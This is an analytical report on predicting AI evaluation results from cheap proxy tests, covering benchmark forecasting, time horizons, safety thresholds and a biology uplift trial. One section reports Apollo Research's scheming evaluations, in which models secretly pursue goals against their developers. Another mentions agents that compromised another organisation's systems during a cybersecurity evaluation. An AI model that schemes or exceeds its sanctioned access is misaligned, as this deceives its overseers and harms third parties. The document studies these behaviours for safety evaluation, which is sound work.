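Proxies have the best chance of working for capability tests, because general ability affects almost every capability and evaluators can usually check whether a model has completed a task. The most expensive tests run the model as an agent that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. Several research groups have tried to predict these results from short questions or from an index that combines existing scores.

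### How PACE predicts agent benchmarks

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted how 14 recent models would score on four agent benchmarks. GAIA contains questions that require web browsing. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs in software projects, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds bugs reported with screenshots. SWT-Bench asks agents to write tests that expose a bug. The proxy questions come from a pool of 44,238 questions in 19 cheap benchmarks, which cover skills such as planning, programming, following instructions and interpreting images.

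For each agent benchmark, the method has four steps:

1. Calculate the rank correlation between the models' scores on each question and their scores on the agent benchmark. A question has a high correlation if strong agents answer it correctly and weak agents don't.
2. Put all the answers in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each question. A technique called singular value decomposition summarises the matrix as a few underlying patterns, and a question's leverage is how much it contributes to them.
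3. Choose 100 questions, some by correlation alone and others by correlation multiplied by leverage.
4. Fit a regression to each of these two groups of questions, and combine the two predictions in a weighted average.

With 100 questions and so few models, countless sets of weights would fit the agent scores perfectly. Song and colleagues therefore reduced the answers to a few patterns and penalised large weights. They also resampled each agent benchmark's tasks 300 times to account for noise in the agent scores. Without resampling, the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 points.

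Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 430 tasks of SWT-Bench costs about $420, while running it on the 100 questions that predict its score costs about a dollar. The saving applies only to new models, because choosing the questions requires earlier models' results on the whole pool and on the agent benchmark. Running a random sample of the agent tasks would also save money, but Song and colleagues found that this cost about 100 times as much as PACE for equally good predictions.

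They used leave-one-out testing, predicting each model's score from the other 13.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

### What 14 models can show

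Each time they held out a model, Song and colleagues chose the questions again using only the other 13. This precaution is important because some questions will seem predictive by chance. If each of the 13 models had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, about 130 of the 44,238 questions would still separate the models perfectly, with every model above some rank right and every model below it wrong, or the reverse. Researchers who chose the questions using all 14 models could pick ones that matched the held-out model's score by luck, and the test would not reveal it.

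Song and colleagues used held-out validation to tune several settings, including how to weight the two predictions, but they do not say whether this tuning excluded the model they were predicting. If it didn't, some leakage remains and the reported errors are somewhat too low.

They also tried Lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and fits the weights in one step. Its average error was 0.5 points on the models used to fit it but 5.7 on held-out models, and its rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.46. PACE's error rose only from 2.9 to 3.8.

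Whether an error of 3.8 points is small depends on how much the models' scores vary. Song and colleagues do not report the error from guessing the average score every time, but one of their Lasso tests probably comes close to it. With a strong enough penalty on weights, Lasso sets every question's weight to zero and predicts the calibration models' average. At the strongest penalty they tried, its rank correlation was 0.00 and its error was 7.5 points. PACE's error is therefore about half that of guessing the average.

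The improvement is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where PACE's error of 2.1 points looks most impressive. Lasso's error there was only 2.8 points, even though its rank correlation was 0.15. The models' scores must be close together for predictions that rank them so poorly to be within three points on average.

Correlations across only 14 models are also imprecise. A rank correlation of 0.67 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9 even if the models were unrelated, and 11 of these 14 have at least one relative from the same developer in the set. Leave-one-family-out testing, which predicts each family's results using only data from the other families, would be a harder test.

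The average error understates the uncertainty for a single new model. If the errors on GAIA are roughly normal, an average error of 5.8 points implies a 95% prediction interval of at least ±14 points. That is precise enough to decide which of several candidates to test fully, but not to show that a model is just below a threshold.

A developer that improved only its model's vision would raise the model's predicted score on SWE-bench Verified without making it better at fixing bugs. Of the 100 questions used for the prediction, 63 come from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web-page images, although the agent's task involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most clearly, whereas most of the models already handle the programming questions. They also warn that prediction errors may grow for models with a different architecture or kind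 of training.

### Predicting more than a hundred tasks at once

The WILD dataset covers many more models, but its targets are easier to predict. It contains 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, the researchers who built WILD repeatedly split the models at random, used 55 for calibration and made predictions for the other ten.

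They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a determines how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The version used with WILD gives each model a general ability and a few more specific ones. After each answer, a program chooses the next question that should reduce the uncertainty in its predictions the most.

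The average error on 112 tasks that the model had not attempted was below 7 points with 16 questions per model, and below 6 with 128. When the researchers made the program favour questions that use fewer tokens (words or parts of words), reaching an error of 7 points took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

Chance accounts for part of this error. Each target score came from 128 questions, and with that many questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% would score about 3.5 points above or below that rate on average. But independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so removing this noise would reduce a 7-point error only to about 6 points.

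The average also hides differences between models. With 16 questions, the hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developer had specialised for mathematics. Evaluators most need individual predictions for models with unusual profiles like this one.

WILD provides little evidence about long tasks because it consists mainly of short questions with clear answers, and its main analysis excludes reasoning models. A small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no clear loss of accuracy when the model used reasoning. Predicting across random splits is also easier than predicting new models from older ones.

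### Reading a model's probabilities

Cross-entropy loss is another kind of proxy, and measuring it doesn't require the model to answer anything. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Developers often use this loss to measure progress because it falls smoothly as they train a model for longer.

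Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that loss was a poor way to compare models from different families. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. Loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark results. A more elaborate measure, based on loss over expert solutions, had a correlation of 0.33. A likely reason is that training a model to reason can make it much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages.

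Patel and colleagues instead run a worked solution through the model and record how well the model predicts it. The solutions came from three strong open models, although people could also write them. The researchers calculated 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely choices. The best single measure had an average rank correlation of 0.54 on benchmarks not used to select it. A combination of three measures reached 0.78, and a weighted combination of all 80 reached 0.81.

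The benchmarks behind these figures were held out, but most of the models were not. In each test, Patel and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the weights, then calculated the correlation across all 18, so the correlation would probably be lower than 0.81 for a set of entirely new models. The method also requires access to a model's probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

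Another of their experiments is closer to the trial-level evidence that developers need, because it compared changes in training data. For each of 25 training datasets, it used a token-level measure from much smaller models to predict how well a billion-parameter model trained on the same data would do on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. This proxy put over 85% of the pairs of datasets in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power needed to train the larger model.

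Patel and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. They predicted its final accuracy on ten benchmarks from results in roughly the first eighteenth of training. The typical error was 2.4 points with the token-level measures and 5.9 with loss. They have not tested any of these methods on agent tasks, where a model that can follow a correct solution might still fail to recover from its own mistakes over several hours of work.

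### Rating what each task demands

The methods so far predict a model's average score, but evaluators may also want to know whether it will succeed at a particular task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method designed to predict this. A language model rates each question on several general scales, such as how much reasoning or subject knowledge it demands. Evaluators then examine how the tested model's success rate falls as each demand increases. The tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

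Suppose model X has an ability level of 5 in reasoning and 3 in chemistry, and model Y has the reverse. Their average scores could be the same, but on a task that demands level 2 in reasoning and level 4 in chemistry, X will probably fail and Y will probably succeed. In practice, evaluators train a separate program on a model's past results to estimate its chance of success from all the task's demands. They can then average these estimates across all the tasks in a test to predict the model's overall score.

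This largely avoids the shortage of unrelated calibration models, because the prediction comes from the model's own successes and failures. But the new tasks must be similar to the ones already rated. For example, a week-long project may require a model to keep track of earlier decisions, which short questions hardly test. If no scale covers that demand, or the model has not been tested at a high level of it, its results on short questions cannot be used to predict how it will perform on the project. The rating model can also misjudge what a task requires.

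METR's time horizon applies a similar idea with a single scale, the time a human expert would need. It predicts a model's average success across tasks much better than its success on a single task. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time cannot predict which tasks fall in which third, but ratings of several demands might.

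### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

The index that forecasters use to predict METR's results also relies on item response theory, but it uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and a capability for each model by fitting them all together to the known scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a good score on a difficult benchmark is stronger evidence that a model is capable.

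Epoch AI fits all the index values together, so one new model's results can shift the values of models with no new test results. Highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their field. To reduce the bias from selective publication, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

For the time horizon, METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, from ones that take a person a second to ones that take more than 20 hours. If a task takes a human expert time t, METR's formula is equivalent to:

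chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because a task of that length gives a chance of 1/(1 + 1). The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each model. The formula also gives the length of task at which the model should succeed 80% of the time:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 11 hours 59 minutes and β is about 0.6, so the 80% time horizon is just over an hour.

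Forecasters fit a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon. Five index points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so each point adds about 15% to the forecast. The fit is close, with an R squared of 0.92 for Epoch AI's index and above 0.99 for Anthropic's internal version, which adds the company's private benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values of the internal version that the consultant read off a chart, because Anthropic did not publish the numbers.

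### How the forecasts compared with METR's results

In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict METR's results for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 by adding four newer benchmarks to the index and fitting a line to eight models. Only one benchmark had scores for both models, and Codex scored 65% on it to Opus 4.6's 63%. But Opus 4.6's forecast came out far above Codex's because of its extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles that the index treated as the hardest benchmark. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published flattering selections of scores, and settled on forecasts of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for Codex.

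Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding these scores to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, look harder. The new forecast for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours. The fit now put Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new scores. By 20 March METR had measured both, and Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon of any model on its list, so adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores had turned a correct ranking into a wrong one.

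The next table divides several forecasts by METR's results. For Opus 4.6, it uses the forecaster's adjusted guess of 8.7 hours.

| Model and success rate | Forecast | METR's result | Forecast ÷ result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 50% | 3.5 hours | about 6 hours | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours | 0.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% | 40.3 hours | above 16 hours | unknown |
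| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.8 |

The forecasts we can check were wrong by factors of about 1.4 to 1.9. Errors of this size are compatible with a high R squared. Suppose the calibration models' time horizons are spread evenly, in doublings, from 3 minutes to 6 hours. Their standard deviation is then about two doublings. With an R squared of 0.92, the standard deviation of the errors is 28% of that, or 0.57 doublings, so a typical error is a factor of about 1.5, and 95% of models should fall within a factor of about 2.2 of their forecasts. By this estimate, the errors for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were within the expected range.

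The forecasts for Mythos Preview are harder to judge. The 50% forecast of 40.3 hours is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable results, and longer than the longest task in its test, which takes 30 hours. Only the 80% forecast can be compared reliably with METR's result. The consultant later reduced it from 5.5 to 4.6 hours in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, after Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and recalculated its index. The new forecast is still 1.5 times METR's result. The 50% forecast for Opus 4.7 fell at the same time, from 18.8 to 15.4 hours. The new index values appear to come from 11 evaluations, while the old ones used 25.

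However, the forecast and the result are for different versions of the model. METR tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index value is for the version it launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. If the launch version was also better at programming, the forecast for it could have been accurate. Testing that version would show whether the forecast was accurate at the 80% level.

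### An uncertain target

A forecast can also look wrong because of how METR calculates the time horizon. METR found that most of the reasonable alternatives it examined shorten the 50% time horizons of recent models. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to these choices because few tasks are long enough to test the model's limits.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Forecast of 8.7 hours ÷ result |
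|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | 0.73 |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1.14 |
| Without publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min | 1.21 |
| With both changes | 5 h 20 min | 1.63 |

The same forecast is 27% too low by one calculation and 63% too high by another. All four results lie within METR's 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the ones that most affected the model's result. These were a handful of machine-learning problems where the goal is the best possible performance, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. METR thinks the gap arose mainly because a few tasks can change the result a lot.

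The noise correction adjusts for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which makes the best models' time horizons too long. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the formula, a strong model should succeed almost every time on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also nearly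 doubled the 80% time horizon, to over two hours.

A similar change of method could raise METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos Preview well above 3.1 hours. But it would also raise other models' 80% time horizons, which would raise the forecast, so it might not close the gap.

METR's time horizon estimates also change when it corrects mistakes or changes its tasks. METR reported that a larger set of tasks, introduced in January 2026, raised the 50% time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and of Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, it fixed an error in its curve-fitting, which reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. These revisions would make a forecast based on the old results look more or less accurate even if the models and their index values had stayed the same.

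The noise in METR's results also makes an R squared above 0.99 surprisingly high. Measurement error in the target limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor can reach, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. METR's 95% confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so the errors have a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If these errors were independent, and the models' measured time horizons had a standard deviation of two doublings, an index that tracked the true time horizons perfectly would have an R squared of only about 0.93.

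One explanation is that the errors are shared across models. All the models attempt much the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise the results of many strong models together, and the regression line would include that error in the trend. If shared errors are the reason, the index can predict METR's results on its current tasks more accurately than those results measure a model's ability to complete long software tasks in general. The close fit may also be luck, since the number of models is small.

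## Early-warning tests and safety thresholds

AI developers use cheap tests to decide which models need an expensive safety assessment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every new frontier model before release. OpenAI describes these as proxies for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. If a model scores below these thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI now improves models more often,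 sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that can keep up.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar shortcut for updated versions of a model. A new frontier model normally gets a full assessment before its first external release. For later versions, Google DeepMind first checks whether the model has become much more capable, partly by using general benchmarks, and may add light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. If it finds no important increase, it doesn't have to repeat the full assessment. General benchmarks would be a poor way to detect an update that improved only the model's virology. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, also starts with low-cost evaluations and adds further measures once a model crosses a general capability threshold.

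Some of these proxy tests are precursor tests, which measure a skill a model would need before it could have the dangerous capability. If the skill does come first, a model that lacks it should not have the capability yet.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a dangerous model that scores below the line, and a false alarm is a safe model that scores above it. ("Dangerous" here means only that the model has the capability in question.)

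Misses are usually much worse than false alarms, which lead the developer to pay for an unnecessary assessment and may delay a release. After a miss, the developer skips the assessment and the safeguards, and may release the model before anyone notices the error. The harms can be very large. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new laws in California and the EU, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage.

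False alarms can delay a model, though. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of Astra, then an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the policy's highest level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could delay any release. The alarm turned out to be correct, but a false one would have caused much the same delay until OpenAI found the mistake.

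Misses are also harder to count than false alarms, because they go undetected if only flagged models get a full assessment. A developer could find some of them by fully assessing a random sample of the models that the proxy test cleared. But it may release only a few frontier models a year, so estimating the miss rate this way would take a long time.

### Apollo Research's back-test

Another way to find misses is to wait until a direct test exists and compare its results with the earlier warnings. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) makes this comparison for scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

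In May 2024, Apollo Research designed two kinds of precursor test. Self-reasoning tests require a model to reason about itself and its situation to complete a task. Theory-of-mind tests require it to keep track of what someone else knows. Apollo based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on these tests. In December 2024, it published direct tests, in which a model receives a goal, discovers that the goal conflicts with what its developers or users want, and has a chance to deceive or undermine them. Both sets had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

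For the back-test, Apollo Research ran 22 models as simple agents, 100 times on each evaluation, and recorded their success rates. It first checked how closely each set of tests followed general capability, and found a correlation of 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for the direct tests. The second correlation was not statistically significant (with 22 models, the cut-off is about 0.42). If general capability were the only thing connecting the two sets, their correlation with each other would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, which is an R squared of 0.11.

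Apollo Research then looked for thresholds that would have worked as a trigger. At each difficulty, it combined ten thresholds on the precursor tests with ten on the direct tests of scheming. A combination produces a miss when a model scores below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold. Some combinations had few misses, but often for trivial reasons. For example, one set the scheming threshold at 0.85, and almost no models scored high enough to be missed. Many combinations in which the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold produced misses. Apollo Research considered the error rates unacceptable where the stakes are high.

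A regression gave similar results. The precursors predicted the direct tests with a low R squared, whether or not their difficulties matched. The easy precursors helped somewhat, while the hard ones made no difference or were misleading. Even these results benefit from hindsight, because evaluators in 2024 could not have known which of the later tests would be easiest to predict.

### Why the precursors failed

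Apollo Research thinks the hard precursors were badly designed. Many required a single unexpected insight, such as noticing that something unusual was interfering with the model's work. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero. A precursor should be easier than the capability it warns about, so models should score higher on it than on the direct test. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones.

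The direct tests were also flawed because they mixed capability with propensity. A model could get a low score because it was unable to scheme or because it didn't choose to, so even a precursor that measured capability perfectly would predict the score badly. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research found that the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an early version. The two versions were probably similar in capability, so a capability test could not have predicted much of the difference.

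Others doubt that the direct tests are a good measure of scheming. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford University, who argues that scheming requires a model to act of its own accord, whereas these tests push it towards a goal. The forum post *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against reporting a single score for scheming, because some errors show up only when someone reads the full record of what the model did. The low R squared therefore shows that the precursors did not predict these particular tests, but not how well they would predict a better measure of scheming.

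Apollo Research presents the back-test as a small piece of evidence, less rigorous than a full paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. Both sets of tests were small and imperfect, and other precursors might work better. But the group had used these precursors to assess a model without anyone knowing how often they would miss.

### What an all-clear is worth

Even a much better test can leave considerable risk. Suppose a proxy test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 20 of the next 100 models are dangerous, the test misses 2 of them and correctly clears 72 of the 80 safe ones. Each of the 74 cleared models therefore still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous.

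Now suppose models have improved and 60 of the next 100 are dangerous. The same test misses 6 of these and clears 36 of the 40 safe models. Of the 42 models it clears, 6 are dangerous, or 14%.

The odds show why the risk rises. An all-clear multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the miss rate divided by the share of safe models that the test clears:

odds after an all-clear = odds before × 0.1 / 0.9

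Passing the test therefore always divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 36, a risk of 2.7%, while odds of 3 to 2 become 1 to 6. To bring the risk in the second case down to 2.7% without more false alarms, the test would have to catch over 98% of dangerous models. However, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises from 69% to 93% as models improve.

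The calculation requires an estimate of how common dangerous models are, and past models can be a bad guide. OpenAI first treated a released model as having High cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026. An estimate based on its earlier releases would have been near zero, but by September the company had placed Astra at the Critical level.

The catch rate may also change. The 90% is an average over all dangerous models, and a test is more likely to miss a model that has only just acquired the capability. Such models are probably most common when developers first approach a threshold.

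### Safety margins

Developers can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the test raises an alarm. Suppose safe models average 50 points and dangerous ones 75.6, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A threshold of 62.8, halfway between the averages, gives the error rates in the previous example.

| Line lowered by | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Risk after an all-clear, 20% dangerous | Risk after an all-clear, 60% dangerous |
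|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 5 points | 3.8% | 22% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 points | 1.1% | 39% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

A 10-point margin brings the remaining risk back to 2.7% even when 60% of models are dangerous, but the test then flags 39% of safe models.

The best margin depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on how many models are dangerous. If 20 in 100 models are dangerous, the first 5 points of margin add about 7.5 false alarms for each miss they prevent, and the next 5 points add about 26. A developer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer a margin of 5 points to one of 10. If 60 in 100 are dangerous, the second 5 points add only about 4 false alarms for each miss prevented, so the same developer would prefer the 10-point margin.

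A safety margin would not have fixed Apollo Research's hard precursor tests. Capable models often scored zero on them, so a threshold low enough to flag those models would flag every model.

The margin also has to allow for progress between tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to set the pass mark low enough to give a warning before a model reached a critical level between tests. In the invented example, if a model can gain 5 points before its next test, a 10-point margin could shrink to 5 points by then.

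Google DeepMind's current policy sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. By October, the company could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level, according to its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The alert came one model generation before this more serious finding, as the policy intends.

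If a flagged model turns out to be far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may adjust the alert threshold. This can prevent needless alarms, but a developer who raises the threshold after each false alarm, and rarely learns about misses, will gradually use up the safety margin between the threshold and the critical level.

OpenAI has built in a margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that the model has it. Once every new model scores too high to be cleared by these evaluations, the developer must either assess every model fully or apply the safeguards to all of them.

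### Direct tests and early warnings

Apollo Research recommends trying to build a direct test of a dangerous capability before settling for a test of a precursor skill. A direct test avoids the assumption that the precursor skill comes first, which failed in Apollo's own back-test.

However, a direct test may detect a capability only once a model has it, which can be too late because safeguards take time to build. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes leading indicators as a source of early warning and discusses how developers can identify the training runs that need fuller evaluation. Time matters most for capabilities that are dangerous even inside the company. For capabilities at its Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

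OpenAI's response to Astra shows the value of acting early. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions more widely. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. By then, experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have acted more than three weeks later. But the preliminary tests seem to have measured hacking ability fairly directly, so the case supports acting on incomplete evidence more than it supports testing for precursors. One correct alarm also does not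 show how many models such tests would miss.

Direct testing can be unsafe even when it doesn't involve pathogens. OpenAI reports that agents compromised another organisation's systems while taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warns that the risks of testing models internally grow with their capabilities.

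Where a direct test is possible but expensive or risky, developers can use a precursor to decide when to run it and how much protection to put in place first. If the precursor wrongly clears a model, developers would run the direct test late or not at all. They can look for these errors by later running the direct test on older models that the precursor cleared. They can then move the threshold or replace the precursor before relying on it for the next model.

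## When the target is usefulness to people

When a target depends on people as well as the model, even a direct test of the model is only a proxy. For example, whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory depends on what the novice asks, whether they notice wrong answers, and how well they carry out the advice.

Uplift is the difference between people's success with a model and their success without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the increase in a non-expert's ability over what public tools alone allow.

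A model that gives more accurate advice can produce less uplift. Suppose model X gives correct advice 90% of the time, but novices can carry out only 20% of it. Model Y is correct 70% of the time but explains its advice more clearly, so novices can carry out 40% of its correct advice. If wrong advice always leads to failure, 18% of X's users succeed and 28% of Y's. If 15% of people succeed using only the internet, the uplift is 3 percentage points for X and 13 for Y, although X would score higher on a test of the models alone.

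### The Active Site trial

In early 2025, models began to outperform experts on cheap biology tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to find out whether such models would help novices do real laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

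The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to create a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

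The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved this, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for single tasks:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
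| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, but the model group did numerically better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

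### How much uplift the trial could have missed

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models greatly reducing novices' completion rate or more than doubling it. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer finished, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. When they combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, they estimated that using models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,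 so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

The trial is more informative about how often novices with models succeed. Four completions out of 77 give a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. So most novices could not do this work in eight weeks, even with the best models of mid-2025.

The result cannot calibrate a proxy for any one model, because participants could switch between several models, and two more, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available during the trial. The trial therefore gives one uplift estimate for a changing set of models, but fitting a line requires a separate estimate for each of several models.

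Getting those estimates would take a much larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. Testing five models separately, with one shared internet-only group, would take about 2,600 novices.

Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, tested a model for uplift before its release. Non-experts wrote attack plans with or without the model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four weapons domains, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. The quality of the instructions therefore poorly predicted where the model would help. The written plans are also a proxy, since nobody carried them out.

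### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

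| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is compatible with the result, given how few people finished. For the model group, the overall forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' forecast of 16% both lie above the 95% interval of 2% to 13%.

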